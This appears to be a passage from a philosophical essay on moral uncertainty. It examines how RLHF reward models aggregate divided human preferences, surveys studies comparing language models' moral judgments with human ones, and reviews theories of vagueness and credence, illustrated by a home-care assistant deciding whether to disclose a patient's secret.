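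One hundred opinions don't justify that much confidence, because people's moral errors are not independent. People who grew up with the same attitudes to family and privacy will tend to make the same mistakes, so 100 of them may provide little more evidence than a few would. If they are wrong more often than right, their approval counts against the act. Some combination of reliability and shared error may give exactly 0.7, but someone would have to argue for it. Using the share of people who accept a moral theory as a credence in that theory would also need such an argument.

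### Seventy percent of whom?

The share also depends on whom we count. Suppose 80 percent of adult children approve of telling the daughter, but only 40 percent of elderly patients do. A sample with three adult children for every patient gives 70 percent approval, and a sample with equal numbers gives 60 percent. Interviewing more people makes each figure more precise, but it doesn't determine which mixture is right.

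An AI developer can make this choice without noticing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the grant.

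A different sample of customers would change the result. The share of people who prefer an option also doesn't measure how much each person has at stake. If 80 percent of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 percent gain 20 points, the average user gains 3.2 points, even though only one in five wants the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited data on which option people prefer isn't enough, in general, to determine which option has the higher average benefit.

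### People who disagree with themselves

A survey that asks each person once also can't distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within each person. If 70 percent say "tell her", that could mean that 70 percent of people firmly believe it and 30 percent firmly reject it, or that everyone is torn and would say "tell her" on seven days out of ten.

People change their answers to moral questions, even within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, following a design that *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had used with groups of 30 and 82. Each person completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise the repeats. On average, people departed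 from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the choice was harder.

Researchers also can't fix this by removing a few careless participants. In the PluriHarms dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad annotators.

Asking people the same question twice helps separate disagreement between people from each person's own indecision. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) compares how often two different people give different answers with how often one person does so when asked again. It proves that the gap, the first rate minus the second, is half of its measure of persistent disagreement. When 70 percent of answers are "tell her", two different people disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of the time. The gap is 42 points if everyone has a firm view,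 because nobody changes their answer. It is zero if each person has a 70 percent chance of answering "tell her" each time, because people then disagree with themselves as often as with each other.

Most real groups are probably somewhere in between. Suppose 75 percent of people lean towards telling her, 25 percent lean against, and everyone gives their usual answer 90 percent of the time. Then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 percent of answers are "tell her". Two answers from different people differ 42 percent of the time, and two answers from the same person differ 18 percent of the time, so the gap is 24 points. The survey understates the support for telling her by 5 points, because random inconsistency pulls every share towards one half.

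Not all inconsistency is random, though. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some people changed their minds while explaining their reasons about whether a patient's dependents matter. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They could have been tired or their views could have been maturing, and their choices alone don't show which. If their views were maturing, averaging a person's early and late answers would give a figure that represents neither.

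### How a reward model combines people

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, and train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses.

The usual reward model assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response *a* to response *b* is

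P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u(a) and u(b) are the scores. This is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, so a lead of 0.85 gives 0.70. The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula suits a single person who knows what she wants and sometimes errs. A developer who pools choices from many people is applying it to people who may want different things. If 70 percent of annotators firmly prefer *a* and 30 percent firmly prefer *b*, the model fits a lead of 0.85, just as it would for one person who prefers *a* and errs 30 percent of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity.

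They proved that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, which is an option's average share of support against the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs, and a model that can give each option any score.

The reason is that, at the best fit (leaving aside any penalty on large scores), an option's fitted probabilities of beating each other option must add up to the sum of its actual shares. The model can match that sum for every option and still be wrong about every individual comparison.

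### Sixty percent lose to forty

Suppose the assistant can (A) tell the daughter, (B) urge the man to tell her himself, or (C) stay silent. Sixty percent of people rank these options A, B, C. The other 40 percent, who care most about his privacy, rank them B, C, A.

Telling her beats urging him by 60 to 40, and it beats silence by the same margin. Everyone prefers urging him to silence. For three options, we can add the shares instead of averaging them:

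- Telling her: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- Urging him: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
- Silence: 0.4 + 0 = 0.4

So urging him comes first. The Bradley–Terry scores that reproduce these totals are about 1.24 for telling her, 1.55 for urging him and 0 for silence. They imply the following probabilities:

| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Urging him over telling her | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Telling her over silence | 0.60 | 0.78 |
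| Urging him over silence | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The model gives a probability of 0.58 that a person prefers urging him over telling her, but only 40 percent of people do. More data would not correct the error, because the model already has the exact shares, and Bradley–Terry scores can't reproduce all three at once.

Urging him is easy to defend as a choice of action, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 percent of people rank telling her last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over polarising ones, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. But the majority's first choice has lost, even though it beats each alternative head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of failure among the known defects RLHF inherits from Borda count. A developer who is content with the compromise might still be misled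 by the 0.58.

The figure also depends on which options the developer includes. If we remove silence, which nobody prefers to urging him, the model gives the correct 0.40. If we instead split silence into two versions that everyone finds equally good, such as saying nothing and changing the subject, the figure rises from 0.58 to about 0.68, although nobody has changed their mind. This matters for chatbots because they can word one answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as duplicates.

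People can also exploit the rule. If the 60 percent falsely rank urging him last, the totals become 1.2 for telling her, 1.0 for silence and 0.8 for urging him, so the majority gets its first choice.

Real reward models can't score every response independently, which adds another source of error. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank response A below response B even when every annotator prefers A.

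### Ways to keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of scores instead of one. In one version, each option has a mean score μ and a spread σ, and

P(a over b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *a* leads by 1 point on average and both spreads are 1, this gives 0.76. If both spreads are 3, it gives 0.59.

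One test of the method used a public dataset in which some annotators had judged how helpful a chatbot's responses were and others how harmless. The training data did not show which question each annotator had answered. When the model was trained on only one kind of judgment, the text of the responses accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77 percent for harmlessness. When it was trained on both kinds together, the figure fell to 53 percent, which showed that relevant information was missing from the data.

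They also tried scoring each response by the low end of its range, which penalises responses that some annotators would rate very badly. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful response 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 13.4 percent for the best version using low-end scores. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

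A wide range of scores could come from disagreement among annotators, from inconsistency in individual annotators' scores, or from annotators answering different questions, and the range alone doesn't show which. It also doesn't measure uncertainty caused by gaps in what the model has learned, which takes other statistical methods to estimate.

Other researchers use several reward functions. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the goal is a small set whose split on each pair of responses matches the annotators' split. The paper proves that a set with an error of at most ε always exists and needs only on the order of 1/ε members. In the man's case, two functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would reproduce all three shares exactly. The 0.6 would then clearly be a share again, rather than a measure of how good an option is.

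Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. It looks for a policy that does at least as well as any rival in head-to-head comparisons. It would choose to tell the daughter, because that option beats both of the others. When no option beats all the others, it chooses among several at random. For example, if a third of people rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that no single choice can represent a group like this. Nash learning would choose each option a third of the time.

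Developers can also keep a single score and change the voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that different loss functions, the formulas that training minimises, correspond to different voting rules, so developers can choose a rule deliberately. Some already change the rule by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before they fit the model. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the model then ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Telling her would come first with two wins, but the data would no longer show that 40 percent of people objected.

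None of these methods can recover information that the annotators never gave. If each person makes only one comparison, a group whose members are all indifferent looks the same as a group split evenly between strong opposing preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these groups apart, under fairly mild assumptions.

### Do models reproduce the human split?

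Several recent studies have compared language models' moral judgments with the distribution of human judgments. They all tested older models, so the exact figures may differ for current ones.

The largest study, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 verdicts from its users. A model reworded each dilemma to disguise its origin, and other models then judged it as many times as people had. The share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 22 points for a panel of different models. The models came close to the human shares when people largely agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the gap was about 34 points for GPT models and 30 for the panel, because the models often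 gave the same verdict nearly every time.

Some of this is sampling error. Each dilemma had about 32 human verdicts, and two samples of 32 from the same evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points on average, which is much less than 30.

The models' reasons also drew on a narrower set of values than people's did. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6 percent of the values in their reasons, compared with 35.2 percent for people's ten most common values. Russo and colleagues drew values at random, in proportion to how often people had mentioned them on similar topics, and told a model to consider them. This reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8, which may be close to the lowest that sampling error allows. But they took the proportions from the same dataset, so it is unclear how well the method would work on another population. The forum's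 users are also not representative of humanity.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found a similar lack of variety in models' answers. They gave eight models 14 choices between two kidney patients, 60 times each, and compared the results with data from an earlier study of people. Among people, 17.31 percent of answers went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.24 to 6.19 percent among the models. In a separate set of dilemmas that had divided people, most models often favoured the patient whom most people had rejected. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option, although people often did.

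Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each. The best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 percent, or from 45 to 66 percent when a coin flip was allowed. The models started to flip coins, but over 60 percent of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. So a model can learn to flip coins more often without learning which decisions people find hard.

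One objection to both studies is that a single model is not a population, so its repeated answers need not vary as much as the answers of many people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a deployed model does answer the same question many times, so the spread of its answers matters. This is a good reason to measure the spread, but the spread may not match the model's estimate of how people would answer. A model might estimate that 70 percent of people favour patient A and still choose A every time. The spread also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In Russo and colleagues' study, raising it from 0 to 1 cut the gap for GPT-4o-mini from 34 points to 25, although the model had no new information about people.

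### Matching for the wrong reasons

A model that matches people's answers in one set of cases may not match them in another. Sauter and Schirmer tested this with 302 dilemmas, which they altered to spell out the benefits of breaking a rule, describe someone's suffering vividly, or involve a family member or friend. Besides the 12-point shift for family and friends, people became 8 points more likely to break the rule after reading about the benefits and 11 points more likely after reading about the suffering. Most models responded most strongly to the benefits, which had the weakest effect on people.

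How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether its answers shifted in the same cases as theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same kind of answer as people in half of the original dilemmas, but its shifts in the family-and-friends versions correlated with theirs at only 0.09. OpenHermes, a much smaller model, agreed with people in just 35 percent of the originals, yet its shifts in the emotional versions correlated with theirs at 0.61. Because the human comparison included only 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that agreement doesn't guarantee similar shifts than it is for any ranking of the models.

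Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, looked at the reasons behind the answers. Three people labeled each of 500 items from ETHICS, a standard set of moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority label 88 to 89 percent of the time. For the items about duties and excuses, annotators and models also had to classify the excuse. People most often called it irrelevant (37.9 percent), while these three models most often called it morally wrong (57.0 percent). In one item, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but most of the people said the theft had nothing to do with the toll, while every model focused on the theft.

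People also differed considerably from each other in which principles, such as honesty and avoiding harm, they selected for the same group of items. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.27 between two people's selections and 0.24 between a person's and a model's. So the low overlap between people and models is mostly not specific to models. The better evidence of a problem specific to models is that they erred in a consistent direction. People cited keeping promises most often for these items, in 26.9 percent of their selections, and the models cited it much less. There were only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Still, an assistant that gives promises too little weight could agree with people about most secrets but misjudge the man's, where "I understand" may have been a promise.

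### What a perfect match would be worth

If the assistant reproduced the human split perfectly, in every context and for the right reasons, it would be an excellent source of information about public opinion. If the family asked how people see such cases, it could say that about 70 percent would tell the daughter, and it could explain why the other 30 percent would not. A model that always gave the majority's answer would hide the minority's view.

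But reproducing the split would be a poor way to decide what to do. If 70 of 100 patients in the man's position would endorse the disclosure on reflection, an assistant that knows only this share could copy the split by telling the daughter in a random 70 percent of cases. It would then do what the patient would endorse in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of cases on average. If it told the daughter every time, it would be right in 70 percent of cases but wrong all 30 patients who would object. To do better for both groups, it would need evidence about each patient.

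## Does a borderline case have a probability?

Some doubts would remain however much evidence the assistant had about the patient. Even if it knew exactly what the man wants and had read every survey about family secrets, it might still be unable to tell whether "I understand" was a promise, and this doesn't seem to be because it is missing some fact about the evening.

The word "promise" is vague because no sharp line separates its clear cases from its borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 definition, which calls a proposition vague when it is "intrinsically uncertain" whether some state of affairs fits it. He meant that the uncertainty comes from the speaker's unsettled habits of language, not from anyone's ignorance. If Peirce was right, it isn't obvious that a 0.7 probability that the assistant promised refers to anything in a borderline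 case.

### From one life to a billion

Moral words are vague too. In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, Schoenfield (2016) describes a series of amputations. It is wrong to amputate a person's arm to save one other life, but permissible to do it to save a billion, and it is hard to believe that amputation becomes permissible at exactly 4,217 lives. In another of Schoenfield's examples, a father watching his two-year-old daughter in a park may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and no particular second seems to make the difference.

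In the home-care case, most people would not want the assistant to tell the daughter about one missed pill, but would allow it to tell her after a year of missed pills and dangerous blood-pressure readings. The series of days between those two points probably includes some on which telling her is neither clearly permissible nor clearly wrong.

A few moral theories have no borderline cases of permissibility. For example, there would be none if our only duty were to produce as much pleasure as possible and it were always precise which act did that. Schoenfield suspects that most plausible theories have some.

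Such a series also produces the sorites paradox. If some number of lives is enough to justify the amputation, then surely one fewer is enough. Repeating this step from a billion lives leads to the conclusion that one life is enough. Something in the reasoning must be wrong, and philosophers who disagree about the mistake also disagree about what a number attached to a borderline claim could mean.

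### "I don't know" is the wrong answer

Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, compares two questions about a glass of water. The person answering can see that it is between 60 and 70 percent full, but the person asking can't see it. The right answer to "Is it at least 65 percent full?" is "I don't know." When the question is "Is it pretty full?", neither "yes" nor "no" seems right, but "I don't know" would be misleading, because it suggests that the speaker can't see the glass very well. "It's about two-thirds full" or "It's a borderline case" would be better.

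Similarly, if the assistant told the daughter there was a 70 percent chance it had promised to keep quiet, she would probably conclude that it had lost part of the conversation. It could avoid the misunderstanding by telling her exactly what was said.

Dorr concludes that reluctance to answer borderline questions has nothing to do with ignorance. This conflicts with the principle that nobody can know a claim whose truth is indeterminate, which Dorr acknowledges almost everyone finds obvious. If the glass is pretty full and the speaker doesn't know it, she is ignorant of something. So the way we talk about the glass is good evidence that borderline cases feel different from ordinary uncertainty, but it doesn't prove that they are different.

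### A boundary nobody can find

According to Timothy Williamson's theory, epistemicism, there is an exact number of lives at which the amputation becomes permissible, but we can't find out what it is. Williamson's reason, as Gamester (2025) explains in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, is that the boundary of a vague word depends on how people use the word, and slight differences in usage would move it. Someone who guessed the boundary correctly could therefore easily have been wrong, and a belief that could so easily have been false isn't knowledge.

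Under epistemicism, the 0.7 is an ordinary credence. Suppose the assistant is certain that the boundary lies between 0 and 1,000 lives and spreads its credence evenly over that range. It then gives 0.7 to "700 lives are enough" and 0.6 to "600 lives are enough". It gives 0.1 to "700 are enough but 600 are not", because that is true only if the boundary lies between 600 and 700. Likewise, "I understand" either was a promise or wasn't, and the assistant can be 70 percent confident that it was.

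On this view, the sorites argument fails because one of its steps is false. The drawback is that we then have to believe our loose and inconsistent use of words has somehow fixed an exact number that nobody chose.

### Many acceptable boundaries

Supervaluationists think instead that our usage leaves the boundary open. "Promise" can be made precise in many acceptable ways, called precisifications or sharpenings. One might require the speaker to use a word such as "promise" or "swear", while another might require only that the listener could reasonably rely on the answer. A claim is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. The claim that "I understand" is a promise is therefore neither true nor false.

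Some claims about borderline cases are still true. "It was a promise or it wasn't" is true because every way of making "promise" precise makes one half of the sentence true. Similarly, Keefe (2016) points out in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* that we readily agree that a patch on the border between red and orange is "red or orange", and that supervaluationists can count this as true even though neither "red" nor "orange" is true of the patch.

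A supervaluationist can also give a borderline claim a number: the proportion of sharpenings on which it is true. If 70 percent of the acceptable sharpenings count "I understand" as a promise, the claim that it is a promise gets 0.7. These proportions obey the rules of probability, but so do the proportions of weight in a pillbox, so obeying the rules doesn't show that a number measures uncertainty. Keefe stresses that the proportions aren't degrees of truth, since a claim that is true on 70 percent of sharpenings is still neither true nor false. She allows that they may sometimes help to model a person's beliefs, but only as a convenient tool.

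I think the proportion is also less objective than it looks, because someone has to decide how to count the sharpenings. Replacing one definition of "promise" with ten that differ only by a comma would change the proportion, much as adding near-duplicate options changed the reward model's scores.

### Degrees of truth

Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees, from 0 to 1. In the usual version, which follows rules from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, the degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A. "A and B" has the lower of the degrees of A and B, and "A or B" has the higher.

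If "it was a promise" is true to degree 0.7, then "it was not a promise" is true to degree 0.3, just as with probabilities. But "it was a promise or it was not" is true only to degree 0.7, while its probability would have to be 1, and "it was a promise and it was not" is true to degree 0.3, while its probability would have to be 0.

The rules also don't account for connections between claims. Suppose "400 lives are enough" is true to degree 0.4 and "500 lives are enough" is true to degree 0.5. Under the rules, "400 are enough but 500 are not" is then true to degree 0.4, although it could hardly be true at all.

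Dorothy Edgington's degrees, which she calls verities, avoid these results. They measure how close a claim is to being clearly true. As Keefe (2021) explains in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, the verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the conditional verity of B given A, which is the value B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true. If we decided that 400 lives were enough, 500 would certainly be enough, so "400 are enough but 500 are not" gets 0.4 × 0 = 0.

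Because verities have the same structure as probabilities, Edgington can explain what goes wrong in the sorites. Suppose the verity of "*n* lives are enough" rises evenly from 0 at no lives to 1 at 1,000. If we count 500 lives as enough, the verity of "499 are enough" is 0.499/0.5 = 0.998. Every step of the argument except the last few is very close to clearly true, but the small shortfalls add up over many steps. In the same way, an author can be confident of each sentence in her book and still be sure that the book contains a mistake.

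Keefe objects that people believe the general claim that if some number is enough, one fewer is always enough too, rather than believing each step separately. That claim has a verity of 0, so it can't seem so convincing because it is close to clearly true. She also doubts that verities offer much guidance in reasoning. Authors can tell by introspection roughly how confident they are of a sentence, but our inclination to believe a complex claim can be a poor guide to its verity, as the general claim shows.

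Edgington also doesn't say why closeness to clear truth should behave like a probability. Decock and Douven (2017) note this gap and try to derive the probabilistic structure from how our concepts relate to each other. *Verities and truth-values* disputes her view that verities and ordinary truth values are compatible descriptions of the same thing. Even if these foundational problems have solutions, a verity of 0.7 would measure how close "I understand" came to being a promise, not how likely it was to be one.

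### Bald and thin

Stephen Schiffer starts from belief rather than truth. He thinks borderline cases produce a special attitude, which he calls vagueness-related partial belief. Someone with this attitude is inclined toward both answers but doesn't think either one is definitely right.

Suppose a man is borderline bald and, independently, borderline thin, and you believe each to degree 0.5. If these were ordinary credences, your credence that he is both would have to be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Schiffer instead uses the lower of the two values, as in Łukasiewicz's rules, so on his view your degree of belief that the man is both should be 0.5.

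MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, uses two coins to contrast uncertainty with borderline cases. If you are about to toss two fair coins, you should give a probability of 0.25 to "the first will land heads and the second tails". But if the first coin is borderline shiny and the second is borderline old, it doesn't seem irrational to half-believe that the first is shiny and the second is old.

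Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, discusses a version in which Tom Cruise loses his hair one strand at a time and gains a little fat with each strand lost. At some point he is borderline bald and borderline fat. Looking at him, you might be 60 percent confident that he weighs over 220 pounds and 60 percent confident that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If the two are independent, you should be only 36 percent confident of both. But if you are hesitantly inclined to call him fat and hesitantly inclined to call him bald, it seems fine to be just as inclined to call him fat and bald.

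The difference could change what the assistant does. Suppose it may tell the daughter only if the danger is "serious" and the man is "confused", and that both are borderline, with a value of 0.7 each. Multiplying the values gives 0.49, while Schiffer's rule gives 0.7. An assistant that acts on anything above 0.5 would tell her if it used Schiffer's rule but keep quiet if it multiplied.

According to Wright, Schiffer's observation is a serious problem for epistemicism. If vague words have hidden boundaries, we are ignorant of a definite fact in both Tom Cruise cases, so our partial beliefs should behave the same way in each. The observation would also count against Edgington, whose rule gives 0.25 for the bald and thin man if the two claims are independent. I find it suggestive but not decisive, because it relies on intuitions about what is reasonable, and people's intuitions about the probability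 that two things are both true are often poor even when nothing is vague.

Schiffer's own rules also have strange results. MacFarlane considers two borderline tall men. You believe to degree 0.5 that the taller man is tall, and to degree 0.4 that the shorter man is. Under Schiffer's rules, you should then believe to degree 0.4 that the shorter man is tall and the taller man is *not* tall, and also to degree 0.4 that both are tall.

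Things get worse when vagueness and ignorance occur together. Schiffer lets a person have ordinary and vagueness-related partial beliefs in the same claim, and requires that the four values for a claim and its negation add up to 1. In one of MacFarlane's examples, John is unsure how many hairs Frank has and how tall Mary is, and some of the possibilities are borderline. Schiffer's method gives these values:

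| Claim | Ordinary belief, for | Ordinary belief, against | Vague belief, for | Vague belief, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank is bald | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Mary is tall | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The first two rows each add up to 1, but the last adds up to 0.97. In that row, the ordinary values follow the rules of probability and the vague ones follow Łukasiewicz's, and nothing guarantees that the results add up to 1. MacFarlane still finds the idea of two kinds of partial belief compelling, but he objects that Schiffer distinguishes them by the norms they obey without fully stating those norms.

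Wright's main objection is to Schiffer's claim that this attitude is what *makes* something a borderline case. A neurological disorder could cause someone to feel the same ambivalence about whether it will snow tomorrow, which isn't a borderline case. Schiffer therefore adds that the ambivalence must come from the person's concept. But if some feature of the concept of a promise produces the ambivalence, then that feature explains the vagueness, and the ambivalence is only an effect. If the concept doesn't produce it, the ambivalence could attach to any claim. Wright thinks this dilemma need not be fatal, but that Schiffer needs an answer to it.

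For an assistant that deals in values, Schiffer's view would apply to much more than promises. MacFarlane reports that Schiffer thinks no moral proposition is determinately true.

### A patch in a bag

Vagueness and ignorance often occur together, so a theory needs a way to combine them. Suppose a bag contains a coloured patch. There is a 50% chance that it is clearly red and a 50% chance that it is a borderline shade, which is red to degree 0.5. How strongly should you believe that the patch is red?

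Nicholas Smith proposes that a degree of belief is an expected degree of truth. For each way things might be, we multiply its probability by how true the claim would then be, and add up the results:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

An epistemicist who thinks the borderline shade is as likely to be red as not would also arrive at 0.75. But the epistemicist would assign 1 to "the patch is red or it is not", while Smith would assign it 0.75, because on Smith's view it is true to degree 1 if the patch is clearly red and to degree 0.5 if the patch is borderline. Smith's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability when there is no vagueness, but not always when there is.

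Some philosophers think 0.75 is a mistake. Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, develops a view on which every claim is true or false and exactly one sharpening is correct, but it is indeterminate which. The view differs from epistemicism because this indeterminacy is not a matter of ignorance. If the correct sharpening counts the borderline shade as red, the patch is red either way, and you should be certain that it is. If it doesn't, your credence should be 0.5. A credence of 0.75 is wrong on every sharpening, so it is definitely wrong.

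The same reasoning applies to "I understand". The assistant knows every word of the conversation, so its credence that it promised should be 1 on some sharpenings and 0 on the others, and 0.7 is definitely wrong. (Williams accepts that such cases can leave it indeterminate what someone ought to do.)

Keefe objects that Smith's formula takes too little account of the believer. Suppose Bob and Cam can both see exactly how tall a borderline tall man is, but Bob is a little more generous with the word "tall". Bob seems to believe more strongly than Cam that the man is tall. Smith's formula gives them the same degree of belief, because they know the same facts and the claim has only one degree of truth. Smith's account lets people differ about how likely each possibility is, as they can with ordinary credences, but not about how true the claim would be in each.

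Smith might meet this objection by using each person's own estimate of the degree of truth. Keefe's points about betting and action seem harder to answer. Smith himself says that people shouldn't make an ordinary bet on a borderline claim, because nobody could settle it. He also describes a bet that pays out in proportion to how true the claim is, and argues that nobody could construct a Dutch book against someone who follows his theory. Keefe replies that such bets are unworkable because people could never agree on the payout.

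Degrees of belief about borderline cases are also only loosely linked to action. Smith thinks that a person's degree of belief is the strength of her tendency to act as if the claim were true. Keefe adapts an example of Edgington's in which someone who wants coffee is offered a drink on the border between coffee and tea. He may not want it at all, and his desire for it may not grow as the drink gets closer to coffee. Keefe thinks there is no single attitude to borderline cases for a theory to describe, because people sometimes half-believe, sometimes feel unsure, and sometimes just call a thing "red-ish".

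### Four steps to zero

Santorio and Williams (2022), in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, raise a problem for nearly everyone who gives a borderline claim a probability between 0 and 1. They start from a principle they call Certainty: if you are certain of a claim, you should be certain that it is determinate. If you were certain that Frida is tall, for example, you should be willing to bet on it at any odds, which would be strange if you doubted that she was determinately tall.

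The proof needs three more premises:

- **Identity.** If you learn A, you become certain of A.
- **Closure.** If your credences are rational, they are still rational after you learn something you had not ruled out.
- **Bound.** If learning A would make you certain of B, your credence in B should already be at least as high as your credence in A.

Let A be "the assistant promised", and suppose the assistant has at least some credence in it.

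1. If the assistant learned A, it would be certain of A. (Identity)
2. Its new credences would be rational (Closure), so if it were certain of A, it would have to be certain that A is determinate. (Certainty)
3. So if it learned A, it would be certain that A is determinate.
4. Therefore its credence *now* that A is determinate must be at least as high as its credence in A. (Bound)

If the assistant is certain that A is indeterminate, its credence that A is determinate is 0, so its credence in A must also be 0.

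The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Santorio and Williams go through the options and what each would cost:

- **Accept the conclusion.** Santorio and Williams read Hartry Field as the leading defender of this view. But many philosophers think that claims about the future are indeterminate. Someone who agrees would then have to reject completely the claim that she will catch her train this afternoon, which makes it hard to plan anything.
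- **Deny Identity.** You would have to say that someone who has learned A might not be certain of A. Santorio and Williams find this extraordinarily implausible as a general solution.
- **Deny Bound.** Bound follows from the usual formula P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), since a conjunction can't be more probable than B. So you would have to give up the formula, at least for claims that are not perfectly determinate, and explain why it fails there.
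- **Deny Closure.** You could say that people only ever learn perfectly determinate claims. But much of what we learn seems to be vague, such as that a man at the door was tall. Andrew Bacon has argued that perception, reflection and testimony give us inexact and possibly vague information.
- **Deny Certainty.** You would have to allow someone to be completely certain that Frida is tall while doubting that she is determinately tall.

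Weakening Certainty doesn't help much. Someone looking at a row of roses that shade from red to orange might be certain that one is red, but slightly doubt that it is *determinately* red. If we allow for such doubts, the proof still shows that your credence in a claim you know to be indeterminate must be close to 0. We could also replace "determinate" with something less demanding, such as "true on at least three-quarters of the sharpenings". In the earlier example, the claim that "I understand" was a promise is true on 70 percent of the sharpenings and its negation on 30 percent, so neither meets this standard. The assistant's credence that it promised would again have to be 0.

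An epistemicist can avoid this result more easily. If "determinate" means something like "knowable", then anyone who learns A also learns that A is determinate, which gives a reason to restrict Closure or the formula behind Bound. Santorio and Williams point out that people who think determinacy has nothing to do with knowledge can't use this explanation. Smith's theory implies Certainty, so he has to deny something else. Williams's 2011 view denies Certainty, because it allows someone to be certain that a patch is red while admitting that it is indeterminate whether the patch is red.

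The result is especially awkward for an AI system that follows all the ordinary rules of probability, including Bayesian updating. If A is indeterminate, so is not-A, and by the proof the system would need a credence of 0 in both, but the two credences must add up to 1. So if the system accepts Certainty and can learn vague claims, it can never be sure that anything is indeterminate. In fact, applying step 4 to both A and not-A shows that it must be certain that one of them is determinate, so it would have to treat every borderline promise as having a definite answer.

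### Is the vagueness in our words or in the world?

Supervaluationists usually locate vagueness in language. This is plausible for "bald", since people can agree about how many hairs someone has while using the word in slightly different ways. Schoenfield argues that this account doesn't work for moral words if moral realism is true, in the sense that moral properties are part of the basic structure of the world regardless of how people think or speak about them.

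Schoenfield gives the example of a couple who agonise over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist brings them detailed surveys of how people in their community use the word "permissible". They analyse the data and find that the abortion is permissible on every boundary consistent with this usage. If the boundary of "permissible" depended on such details of usage, this would settle the matter. But Schoenfield thinks surveys of usage can't answer a moral question like that, although they could sensibly answer whether someone is bald.

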